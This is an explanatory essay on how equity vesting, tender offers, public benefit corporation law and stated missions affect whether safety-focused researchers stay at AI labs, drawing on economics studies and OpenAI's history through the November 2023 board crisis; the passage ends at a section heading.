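# Mission-driven governance and the retention of safety-focused staff at AI labs

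## How equity, outside offers and a public mission bear on the decision to stay

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence describe themselves as safety-minded. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both state a public purpose alongside profit, and both have hired researchers who came partly because of it. Safety-focused staff are employees who work on making AI systems safe or who say they joined a lab mainly because of AI risk.

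Many of these people now hold very valuable shares, and rivals want to hire them. Meta has made senior AI researchers nine-figure offers, occasionally reaching $1 billion, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. The safety-minded labs have responded with more pay. They also have mission-driven governance, meaning legal and internal rules meant to hold a company to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. Whether such rules keep people at a lab, or keep them committed while they are there, depends first on how the pay works.

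### Equity, and how an employee can lose it

Equity is pay in the form of a claim on the company's value. An option gives the employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of an option with a strike price of $10 when the share is worth $50, so the holder gains $40 by using it. A restricted stock unit is the company's promise to give the employee a share once certain conditions are met.

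Both kinds of equity vest, meaning the employee comes to own them on a schedule. An employee who leaves early forfeits the unvested part to the company. The law firm Orrick (2026) gives the market standard as four years with a one-year cliff. Under that standard, nothing vests before the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant vests at once, and another forty-eighth vests each month after that. Someone who leaves after two years keeps half of the grant. The cliff prevents a new hire who leaves after three months from taking any shares. Labs vary the terms, and Jacobs reports that OpenAI has ended its six-month minimum.

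Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because they have no public market. Staff may also owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it, which Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, treats as a problem for retention. A tender offer relieves this by letting staff sell some of their shares for cash in a sale the company arranges. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years' service. They could each sell up to 20 percent of their shares, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. On those terms, someone with $5 million in shares could sell $1 million, while someone with $50 million could sell only $2 million, or 4 percent.

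Wilson presents such sales as a way to keep staff who would otherwise grow frustrated. Wilson cites executives who deal in private shares or in data about them, but doesn't count how many staff left before and after a sale. The argument is plausible, but employees who have cashed out also have one less reason to stay.

A stock market listing, or initial public offering, opens a public market for a company's shares, but insiders usually have to wait before selling. They agree to a lock-up period because a rush of insider sales could depress the price and suggest that insiders have little confidence in the company. Cooley (2025), another law firm, puts the traditional length at 180 days and notes that some companies now release employees earlier. Anthropic's listing of November 2026 has a staggered release, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists both former and current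 employees among the holders it covers. Unlike vesting, a lock-up does not depend on staying employed. Someone who resigns during a lock-up keeps their vested shares and waits to sell them, much as a colleague who stayed does.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Some labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs Anthropic among others, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the welfare of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit that its charter names. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists, that benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term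 good. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that those materially affected include employees, as well as customers, suppliers and local communities.

The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) has room to refuse money. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, clarified how much on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had run short of cash, and two of its largest lenders obtained control through a financing deal. The plaintiffs alleged that the board committee reviewing the deal had breached its duties. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control must generally seek the best price for shareholders. According to Reed Smith, the court held that this duty does not bind PBC directors and dismissed every claim.

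It did so under a statutory safe harbour. A director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Morrison Foerster (2026) stress that the plaintiffs failed to plead facts that would overcome this protection, even though the case concerned a change of control, which courts usually scrutinise more closely. The safe harbour would protect a lab's board whether it delayed a profitable model for the sake of safety or released it, so long as the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

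Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so being an employee or a member of the public does not give someone the right to sue. Shareholders must hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, the minimum is the lesser of 2 percent and shares worth $2 million. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum for suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, according to the law text Open Casebook.

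A listing would make it easier for staff with valuable shares to sue. Wilson gives Anthropic's valuation in its most recent private round as $900 billion, so the 2 percent threshold is $18 billion, far more than almost any group of employees holds. After a listing, one researcher with $2 million in shares would qualify, as would forty colleagues with $50,000 each. They would have to sue as shareholders, and they would face the same safe harbour that defeated the MPower plaintiffs.

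Delaware's law on public benefit corporations does not specify how much weight the public benefit should carry against profit. The board chooses its own objectives and measures of progress, and must report on them to shareholders only every two years. Publishing the report and getting outside certification are optional. Shareholders can also vote to give up public benefit status. Since 2020 this has taken a simple majority of the outstanding stock rather than two thirds, unless the charter sets a higher threshold, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*. Anthropic has added a trust that elects most of its directors, but it still warns investors that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The Delaware subchapter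 does not cover pay, hiring or the treatment of a researcher who objects to a decision.

### The decision as an inequality

Suppose that a safety researcher at such a company receives an offer from a rival. In its simplest form, she stays if

P + U + M ≥ O + V

Here P is the pay she expects from her present lab over some period, U is the unvested equity she would forfeit by leaving, and M is the value, in money, she places on the lab's mission and on working towards it there. On the other side, O is the rival's offer over the same period and V is the value she places on the work at the rival. Vested equity appears on neither side because she keeps it either way, unless her contract lets the company take it back or stop her from selling it.

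In this invented example, the researcher receives a grant worth $1 million when she joins, on the standard four-year schedule. The company's value rises tenfold during her first year and then stays level, so the whole grant is worth $10 million. Her salary is $500,000 a year, so P is $2 million over the next four years. She values her lab's mission at $1 million more than the work at the rival. The example excludes taxes and later grants.

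| Time of leaving | Equity kept | Equity forfeited | Offer needed to match | Offer needed had the shares not risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after one year | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $10.5 million | $3.75 million |
| After two years | $5 million | $5 million | $8 million | $3.5 million |
| After four years | $10 million | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |

A day before her first anniversary, she would forfeit the full $10 million by leaving, so the rival would have to offer her $13 million. Three years later, $3 million would be enough. Her opinion of the mission has not changed, but someone who counted departures without considering the vesting schedule could easily mistake the end of her grant for a loss of faith. Employers know that vesting makes it easier to leave, so they make further grants before the old ones run out, which keeps U from falling to zero.

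The rise in value also makes it more expensive for a rival to hire her. The lab granted her shares worth $1 million, but if she left after one year, the rival would have to pay $7.5 million at today's prices to replace what she would lose. If the rival's shares are publicly traded, however, they are easy to sell, so a dollar of them may be worth more to her than a dollar of equity in a private company.

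### What wealth changes

The inequality counts every dollar alike. People mostly do not. A common assumption in economics is that the satisfaction a person gets from wealth, or utility, grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Under that assumption the gain from another $10 million depends heavily on the starting point:

- from $0.5 million to $10.5 million, the gain is ln(10.5 / 0.5) = ln 21, or about 3.0;
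- from $50 million to $60 million, the gain is ln(60 / 50) = ln 1.2, or about 0.18.

The same cheque adds roughly seventeen times as much utility for the poorer researcher. If the mission is worth a fixed amount of utility, m, to each of them, the payment x that would just make up for giving it up satisfies ln(w + x) − ln(w) = m, where w is present wealth, and so x = w(eᵐ − 1). With m at 0.5, the researcher with $0.5 million would give up the mission for about $0.32 million, and the one with $50 million would want about $32 million. Because this payment rises in proportion to wealth, the worked example, which held the mission's value at $1 million throughout, understates what a rival would have to pay her once she is rich.

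Wealth makes researchers harder to sway with money, but it also makes them freer to quit. Suppose both researchers have $5 million in unvested shares on top of their other wealth, which is $0.5 million for one and $50 million for the other. Both come to think that the lab has abandoned its purpose, so staying would lower each one's utility by 0.5. Forfeiting the shares would lower the poorer researcher's utility by ln(5.5 / 0.5), about 2.4, so she stays. It would lower the richer one's by ln(55 / 50), about 0.1, so she resigns.

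Two things weaken this result. First, the wealth has to be spendable, and someone who has resigned can't pay rent with $50 million in shares she cannot sell. Second, the assumption fits badly with people who plan to give their money away. A charity can do about as much with a rich donor's next $10 million as with anyone else's, so an outside offer, or the loss of unvested shares, may matter to a researcher who has promised most of her fortune to good causes almost as much as if she were not rich. A giving pledge could make her care less about money for herself while giving her a respectable reason to keep earning it.

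### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Arguments about money and mission at AI labs often conflate four separate effects. The best known is that equity keeps people from leaving. Only unvested equity does this, and it does so whether or not employees believe in the mission. Even a researcher who has lost all confidence in her employer may well wait for the next vesting date.

Equity can also bias judgement. An employee whose wealth depends on the share price has a motive to find the company's safety measures adequate and a proposed delay excessive. This can affect even an honest employee, and she may never notice it. The bias lasts until she sells her shares, even if they have already vested. Directors who own stock have the same motive, but Delaware law does not treat stock ownership by itself as a conflict of interest when they balance profit and purpose.

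Employees are freer to leave when they have wealth they can use, so tender offers and the end of a lock-up make resigning easier. A tender offer can also reduce the bias that comes from owning part of the company, because sellers keep a smaller stake. But a rule such as Anthropic's two-year service requirement gives newer employees a reason to stay until they qualify to sell.

Finally, high pay changes who applies. A lab that pays modestly tends to get researchers who would turn down more money elsewhere. If it then pays as much as anyone, it still gets them, but it also gets people who would have gone wherever the pay was best. Average commitment falls even though nobody has changed their mind. Rapid hiring leaves plenty of room for this effect. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the prospectus that Anthropic had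 some 940 staff at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, so more than four in five had been there for less than two years. These figures don't measure what the newcomers believe, and they cover all staff, not only safety researchers.

Separating these effects requires dates and individual histories. If resignations cluster just after vesting dates, equity was probably holding people. If they follow a cash sale among staff who still had a lot to forfeit, the freedom that the cash gave them is the more likely cause. Bias should show in what people say and approve while they remain. If the kind of applicant has changed, late hires should differ from early hires, while the early hires themselves stay the same. A retention rate, the share of a group of hires still at the company after a stated time, cannot distinguish these effects.

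### Where governance could help

Mission-driven governance mainly affects M, the value of the mission. M is what the mission would be worth to the researcher if the company kept to it, multiplied by the probability she assigns to the company doing so. If the mission would be worth $3 million to her, it adds $2.4 million to the value of staying at a probability of 0.8, but only $0.6 million at a probability of 0.2.

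A company can select people who place a high value on its mission, for example by using culture interviews to test whether candidates agree with its mission and values. Stating a mission also helps attract such people, and newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic's prospectus presents its mission as an advantage in attracting talent. But these employees also lose the most if the company strays from the mission. The same fall in probability, from 0.8 to 0.2, takes $1.8 million off the value of staying for the researcher above, but only $0.3 million for a colleague who valued the mission at $0.5 million. A company that selects strongly for belief in its mission should therefore expect more resignations if it strays from it.

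A lab can also try to make its promises credible, which raises the probability that it will keep them. A promise is credible when breaking it would harm the lab, or when the people most tempted to break it lack the power to do so. A values statement, which says publicly what the company will put before profit, is credible only to the extent that embarrassment would harm the company. Public benefit corporation status alone does not add much more credibility, because no outsider can enforce it and shareholders with a majority of the stock can end it. An independent trust with votes on the board could add more, depending on who can overrule it.

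The remaining option is to give staff a say. Researchers who can contest a decision from inside have an alternative to resigning, and a company that expects to be challenged has a reason to behave well. Anthropic's filing provides for a class of employee stock that carries votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But employee votes bring back the problem of biased judgement, because most of the voters also own shares whose price depends on the outcome. Whether these votes protect the mission depends on what staff want when they cast them.

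A lab could thus keep every safety researcher it has hired but lose their commitment, so that most of them no longer object to anything. A departure can also benefit safety, because outsiders see little of how a lab weighs risk against revenue, and a researcher who resigns can tell regulators and the public what she saw. Giving up equity makes her account more credible, particularly if she is not already rich, since few people forfeit $5 million to make a point they do not believe. But the lab loses someone who might have slowed a bad decision, and her successor may care less. Whether her departure helps safety overall depends on how much influence she still had inside the lab and how freely she can speak after leaving.

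## What studies of other firms find about pay, mission and leaving

Rules that make a lab's mission more credible can keep a researcher only if she would give up something for that mission. How much she would give up is hard to measure at AI labs, because pay, promises and rivals' offers all change at the same time. Economists and management scholars have had better conditions for research in other industries. They have compared several job offers to the same scientist, told some applicants but not others about an employer's good works, and used swings in the stock market to separate the effect of going public from the kind of company that does so.

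### A model of motivated workers

Besley and Ghatak (2004), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out what a mission does to pay when workers care about it. In their model an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success equals the worker's effort, e, and effort costs her e²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a low fixed wage, w, and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. It is also worth θ to a motivated worker whose employer shares her mission. She therefore chooses the effort

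e = b + θ

The worker's motivation, θ, is the value she places on success, and a unit of it has the same effect as a unit of bonus. If she has poor alternatives, the employer does best by offering a bonus of (π − θ)/2, where π is the value of success to the employer, or no bonus if she values success more than the employer does. If she could get a high payoff, u, elsewhere, the employer has to offer a bonus of √(2(u − w)) − θ to keep her, where w is her fixed wage.

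Suppose that success is worth 0.6 to the employer and the fixed wage is zero. One worker does not care about the mission, and another values success at 0.2. Any outside offer is worth 0.125 to either worker.

| Value of the mission to the worker | Alternatives | Bonus | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Poor | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | Poor | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | Outside offer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | Outside offer | 0.3 | 0.5 |

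In Besley and Ghatak's model, a motivated worker always accepts a smaller bonus than an unmotivated colleague, but works harder only when both have poor outside offers. When outside offers are good enough to determine pay, the two work equally hard and the mission only saves the employer 0.2 in the model's units. That saving does not grow with the offer, so it would be a small part of what a lab pays researchers who receive enormous offers. Under logarithmic utility, by contrast, the money needed to make a worker give up the mission rose in proportion to wealth. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the worker starts with no wealth and values every dollar equally, so we cannot tell from it which result applies to rich staff.

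Evidence from hospitals gives the model some support. For-profit hospitals use performance bonuses for managers more than non-profit hospitals do. At non-profit hospitals, top managers' pay is only weakly linked to economic performance on average, but the link grew stronger as managed care increased competition. Besley and Ghatak attribute the stronger link to managers' better outside options, which forced non-profits to set pay more as businesses do.

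The model also gives employers a reason to have trustees. An employer that has hired people for a mission may later be tempted to depart from it, and workers who foresee this are hard to recruit. Besley and Ghatak suggest that non-profit status, a board of trustees or giving staff some discretion over the mission can commit the employer to it in advance. They expect outside money to do damage if it comes with conditions, since a donor who pays for a change of mission demotivates the people who joined for the old one. An investor who pushed a safety-minded lab towards faster releases would have the same effect. However, an organisation is harder to change when its staff share a mission.

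### What scientists and freelancers will give up

Comparing salaries across companies is a bad way to find out whether people accept lower salaries for work they value. The most able scientists tend to get both the highest salaries and the most freedom, which can hide any salary they give up for that freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern avoided this problem by comparing the offers each person received, which holds ability constant. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and looking for long-term jobs. Of these, 66 had received more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers. Williams (2015) explains the method and results in *Scientific workforce*.

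Stern recorded whether each employer let researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their own projects. Among offers to the same person, the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, although across different people such jobs tended to pay more. The result for offers to the same person held when Stern left out academic jobs. He also checked that accepted and rejected offers were comparable, since a low salary might have meant that an employer was not serious.

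The sample is small, and the scientists' motive is uncertain. Publishing builds a reputation, so a scientist who takes less pay to be able to publish may expect to earn more later. A safety researcher who insists on publishing could have the same motive.

Stern's comparison may also understate how much pay scientists would give up for freedom, because freedom can make them more productive and they may receive part of the gain. For example, a scientist might be willing to give up $20,000 a year to be able to publish, and publishing might raise the value of her work by $30,000. If she receives half of that gain, the job that lets her publish pays only $5,000 less. If she receives four fifths of it, the job pays $4,000 more, even though she values publishing just as much. High pay at a safety-minded lab therefore doesn't prove that its staff place little value on the mission.

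Williams then discusses a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), which starts from Stern's finding and concerns control over the choice of research. A company can order a scientist to pursue the most profitable line of work, but she will want a wage of R + (1 − α)z to accept such a job. R is what she could earn outside science, α is the probability that she would have chosen the profitable line anyway, and z is the cost to her of doing work she would not have chosen. If z is $100,000, she will want $10,000 more than R when α is 0.9 and $60,000 more when α is 0.4. A lab that moves safety researchers to product work against their wishes makes the job worth less to them, even if their pay stays the same.

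Startups appear to benefit from a similar preference. They pay much less than large established companies, but according to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, Roach and Sauermann found that able scientists and engineers go there for the work. Some researchers had taken the lower pay as a sign that startups could not attract able people. A startup is more like an AI lab in its early years than a hospital is, but loving the work is not the same as believing in a public purpose.

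Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested the effect of an employer's conduct separately from that of the job. She recruited freelancers online for short tasks, told some of them about the employer's social responsibility, and observed what pay they would accept. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. On Elance, where a real start-up was hiring, those who had read about its social responsibility bid 44 percent less for the same job. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the company was fictitious, the effect was marginal on average but strongest among the best performers, who gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

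These choices had money at stake, which matters because people do not always act as they say they would, particularly when asked about their own generosity. A culture interview that asks candidates what they would sacrifice for the mission has the same problem, because candidates are only making a promise, and making it could help them get the job.

Burbano's workers may have accepted less pay out of self-interest rather than altruism. Her survey in the Mechanical Turk experiment suggested that they took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. Even a selfish person would accept less pay for that. If the same thing happens at AI labs, a public mission will attract people who mainly want a decent employer, and a lab that treats its own staff badly will weaken the mission's appeal even if its safety work is excellent.

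A message about social responsibility can affect a company's workforce by changing who applies or how people behave once hired. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List designed a field experiment to separate the two effects. They created a company, hired real workers, and used data on more than 1,100 job seekers to estimate a model of how people respond to pay and to the company's social responsibility. A lab that weakened its mission would first notice a change in its recruits if the mission had worked only by attracting applicants. Existing staff would also put in less effort if the mission had motivated them at work.

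### From accepting less pay to staying longer

People who accept lower pay at the start do not necessarily stay. Bode, Singh and Rogan studied retention directly in *Corporate Social Initiatives and Employee Retention*, using records on about 10,000 employees of a global management consulting firm. Employees who took part in the firm's social initiative were more likely to remain. The records covered more than six years, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Corporate social impact initiatives make employees more loyal*. Participants also took a temporary pay cut, which Bode, Singh and Rogan (2016) interpret in *Corporate Social Initiatives Facilitate Employee Retention* as a willingness to share the burden with the firm.

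But employees chose whether to take part. Someone who expects to leave within months has little reason to accept lower pay for a project at the firm, so the initiative may have attracted people who were going to stay anyway. Burbano notes that the consultants who took part were also better performers than those who did not. They may be happier at the firm, or they may have more offers from elsewhere, so it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Columbia Business School reports newer research by Burbano that also links short social-impact activities to better retention. Even so, the evidence that people will accept lower pay to work for a good employer is stronger than the evidence that a good cause keeps them there.

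Working for a good cause can also make people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 3,000 workers for a field experiment and found that 20 percent more of them shirked their main duty when the employer introduced social responsibility. Further treatments suggested moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves a lapse elsewhere. The study measured ordinary shirking, so it is only weak evidence about safety evaluations at an AI lab. Still, a researcher who believes she works for the responsible company could use that belief to excuse approving something without enough scrutiny.

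None of these studies isolates the effect of a benefit corporation's legal form. Burbano varied a message, and the consulting firm offered a project; neither changed what directors owe to shareholders or who could remove them. A company that becomes a benefit corporation is likely to differ from its competitors already, so lower turnover afterwards would be weak evidence that the legal form helped. A better test would compare companies whose shareholders narrowly approved the change with those whose shareholders narrowly rejected it. Besley and Ghatak give a reason to expect some effect from rules that prevent mission drift, but their argument depends on those rules actually binding the employer.

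### Option grants and the delay of departures

Research on equity bears more directly on the decision to leave. *The option to quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that turnover fell in the years after companies gave large grants of stock options to a broad range of employees. This alone does not show that the options caused the fall, since a company might grant them when its prospects are good and employees would stay anyway. The paper therefore examined unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, which alter what an employee would forfeit by leaving without any new decision by the employer. The results were consistent with a causal effect.

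Most of the effect was temporary. In the third year after the year of the grant, turnover rose by as much as it had fallen in total until then. For example, a company that would normally lose 100 people a year might lose only 90 in the year of the grant and in each of the next two years, but it would then lose 130 in the year after that. Over the four years it would lose 400 people with or without the grant. Measuring only the first two years would make it look as if options had reduced turnover by a tenth.

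For some employers, it is enough to delay departures. Aldatmaz and colleagues write that departing employees take knowledge with them and are expensive to replace, so keeping them an extra year or two has value. An AI lab may gain more from the delay than most companies, because the knowledge a researcher takes to a rival loses value as methods change.

An earlier version of the study, *The Option To Quit*, also reported a larger effect at market leaders, meaning companies with a high market share, high profit margins or a high market value relative to book value. The leading AI labs would fit at least part of that description. But the result applies to companies that were leading when they granted the options. If a company later falls behind, its options can become worthless and no longer give employees a reason to stay.

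Chila and Devarakonda (2024) argue that giving stock options to staff below executive level makes them less likely to move to other employers but more likely to leave and start companies. If so, an employer that counted only the staff it lost to other employers would overestimate how well its options retain people.

### What a listing does to staff

In *IPOs and Innovation*, Bernstein (2012) explains that going public could help a company's research by making capital easier to raise, or harm it through market pressure and the departure of employees. Comparing listed companies with private ones cannot show which effect is larger, because companies choose when to list. If they list after their best discovery, their later work will look worse even if the listing did no harm.

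Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Since weaker companies might be the ones that withdraw, he also used changes in the NASDAQ index during the period after filing, when a company's banks gauge investors' interest. A fall in the index during that period makes the company more likely to withdraw, but has little to do with the quality of its research. Market movements therefore lead some companies to list and others to stay private, roughly at random.

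After companies went public, skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The quality of the companies' own innovation, measured by their patents, fell by about 40 percent in a study of nearly 2,000 companies (Stanford GSB, 2013). An earlier draft of the study estimated a 50 percent decline (Bernstein, 2011). But the companies also hired new people and acquired innovations from outside.

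The lottery provides evidence only about companies whose decision to list depended on market conditions. A leading AI lab may well be so sought after that it would list in almost any conditions, in which case the results are of little relevance to it. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, much of which consists of tests, internal reports and arguments with colleagues.

Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2025) made the same kind of comparison for the whole workforce and found that successful listings led more high-wage employees to leave for startups. An earlier version, *Going Entrepreneurial?*, used US Census data on employees and their employers and found that these moves accounted for the rise in turnover, while departures to established companies did not change. Its proposed explanation is that a listing makes many employees' stock grants valuable, which leaves them wealthy enough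 to take the risk of joining a startup.

Earnings growth did not change significantly for employees who had joined before the listing, but people hired afterwards received larger pay increases when they joined. A listing may therefore attract more people who come for the pay, though pay records don't measure what either group thinks of the company.

Staff also become less satisfied after their company goes public. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Cost of Going Public* (2025) reports that employees' ratings of their companies fell significantly after listing, based on 3.7 million Glassdoor reviews posted between 2008 and 2022. People choose whether to post a review, so the ratings may not represent all staff, and a low rating doesn't mean the reviewer resigned. If the ratings are accurate, though, some people who stay after a listing like the company less than they did before.

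### Predictions for AI labs

If labs resemble the companies in these studies, their retention should be highest soon after a large equity grant and worsen about three years later, though further grants would postpone the decline. A lab that has recently hired most of its staff would therefore look good on almost any measure of retention, whether or not it has a mission. Comparing labs fairly would require following people hired at the same time through their whole vesting schedule.

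After a lab goes public, the departures to watch for are those of senior, highly paid researchers who leave to start something new. Safety-focused staff could start a new lab, a non-profit research group or a company that tests other companies' models. Departures should rise once staff can sell their shares, though moves to established rivals may not increase.

The studies of mission predict that safety-focused staff will turn down offers somewhat above their present pay. Testing this requires comparing the offers that the same person received from different labs, as in Stern's survey, because average pay also reflects ability. If Besley and Ghatak are right, this pay discount is a fixed sum, so a large enough offer will outweigh it. If the value of the mission instead rises with wealth, the wealthiest staff who believe in the mission should be the hardest to hire away. A lab that breaks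 a promise about its mission should lose part of the discount, and would then have to pay more, accept less effort or see staff leave.

### Reasons the findings may not transfer

The most obvious difference is the amount of money involved. Jobs on Elance were typically worth a few hundred dollars, and tasks on Mechanical Turk rarely paid more than one. A 44 percent discount is $132 on a $300 job, but it would be $44 million on a $100 million offer. Nothing in the studies suggests that people would give up the same percentage when the sum is that large.

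Researchers who work on the most capable models also have few employers to choose from, whereas a freelancer who dislikes one client can find thousands of others. A safety researcher who leaves a leading lab may have to join a direct competitor or lose access to the systems she wants to study. A startup can offer that access only if it raises enough money to train such systems or persuades a lab to share them. This could keep departures low even among researchers who are unhappy. Having few employers also makes each one's behaviour matter more. Google, Apple and other Silicon Valley companies once found quits so costly that they colluded illegally to limit them, as Aldatmaz and colleagues recall. The leading labs currently bid against one another for researchers, but they could stop doing so.

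Besley and Ghatak assume that giving money away is an imperfect substitute for working on the mission, partly because people value their own involvement. This assumption holds less well for staff who have pledged to give away most of their wealth. If such a researcher took a rival's offer to fund safety research, she would appear in any of the studies above to have chosen pay over mission.

AI labs differ most from the firms in these studies because some safety-focused staff think the product itself may be dangerous. The employers in Burbano's experiments did good alongside an ordinary business whose success nobody had reason to fear. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the worker's benefit from success is never negative. If it were −0.2 in the earlier example, the employer would offer a worker with poor alternatives a bonus of 0.4 instead of 0.3 and get an effort of only 0.2. To match the outside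 offer, it would have to pay a bonus of 0.7, which is more than success is worth to it.

Yet people who fear a catastrophe from AI do join AI labs and stay. A teacher who leaves a school gives up her part in its mission, but a researcher with this fear will be exposed to the catastrophe wherever she works. She stays because she thinks she makes a difference by being there. If she comes to believe that she can no longer influence decisions, she loses that reason to stay, even if the lab's stated purpose is unchanged and she still agrees with it.

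## OpenAI from 2018 to 2024: a charter, nonprofit control and equity tied to silence

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no shares to give its staff. In its Charter, a values statement published in April 2018, it took on the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would try to build such systems itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

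In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. In a later post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described this as a way to advance safety instead of racing in the last stage of development.

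OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. A researcher who joined because of the promise had to trust whoever would be running the company at that point. The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Staff had no equity in 2018, so keeping the promise then would have lost them only their place in the race, but they soon received equity.

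### The capped-profit company

OpenAI formed a for-profit partnership on 19 September 2018, according to its court filing (OpenAI, 2025), and announced it as OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). The lab expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and for attracting and keeping talented people. About 100 people worked for the partnership at the time.

Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on profits but no control. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Each partner's return had a cap, which was 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. If a first-round investor put in $1 million and her share of the profits came to $250 million, she would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would receive the other $150 million.

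Staff received profit participation units, a form of equity that OpenAI devised for this structure. The units resembled restricted stock units, but had a cap on profits and no votes. OpenAI wanted the cap to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophic. But a cap does this only for people who expect to reach it. If the cap were 100 times the units' original value, an employee whose units had risen thirtyfold would still gain as much from the next dollar of profit as she would at an ordinary company. OpenAI also loosened the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

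OpenAI dealt with conflicts of interest more directly. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with the interests of investors and staff. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed this term in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

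The mission seems to have helped OpenAI recruit. In a 2025 brief to a federal court, twelve former employees said it had attracted them to the company, Fortune (2025) reports. The brief accused OpenAI of betraying that mission, so they had some reason to stress how much it had meant to them. It concerned a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, over the company's turn towards profit. The case went to trial in 2026, after OpenAI had converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

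The trial produced much of the testimony about how the structure worked in practice. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Tasha McCauley, who joined the nonprofit's board in November 2018, had believed that it could resist pressure from investors. But the directors could oversee the company only if its executives told them what was going on.

### The board removes Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as a director. Four directors remained: McCauley; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it, according to Fortune (2024). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified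 that he had spent months gathering evidence, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). The staff heard almost none of this in November 2023.

Brockman resigned. On Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered to hire him, Altman and any employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday staff circulated a letter saying that the signatories might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

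The number of signatures rose throughout the day. That morning, Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported more than 500 from about 700 employees. By evening, Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported more than 700 out of 770. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the day's final figure as 747 out of 770, or 97 percent. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). These figures cover all staff, and none of the reports includes a separate count of safety researchers.

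The directors held out through Monday, but within days they reinstated Altman. McCauley and Toner left the board.

### Why almost everyone signed

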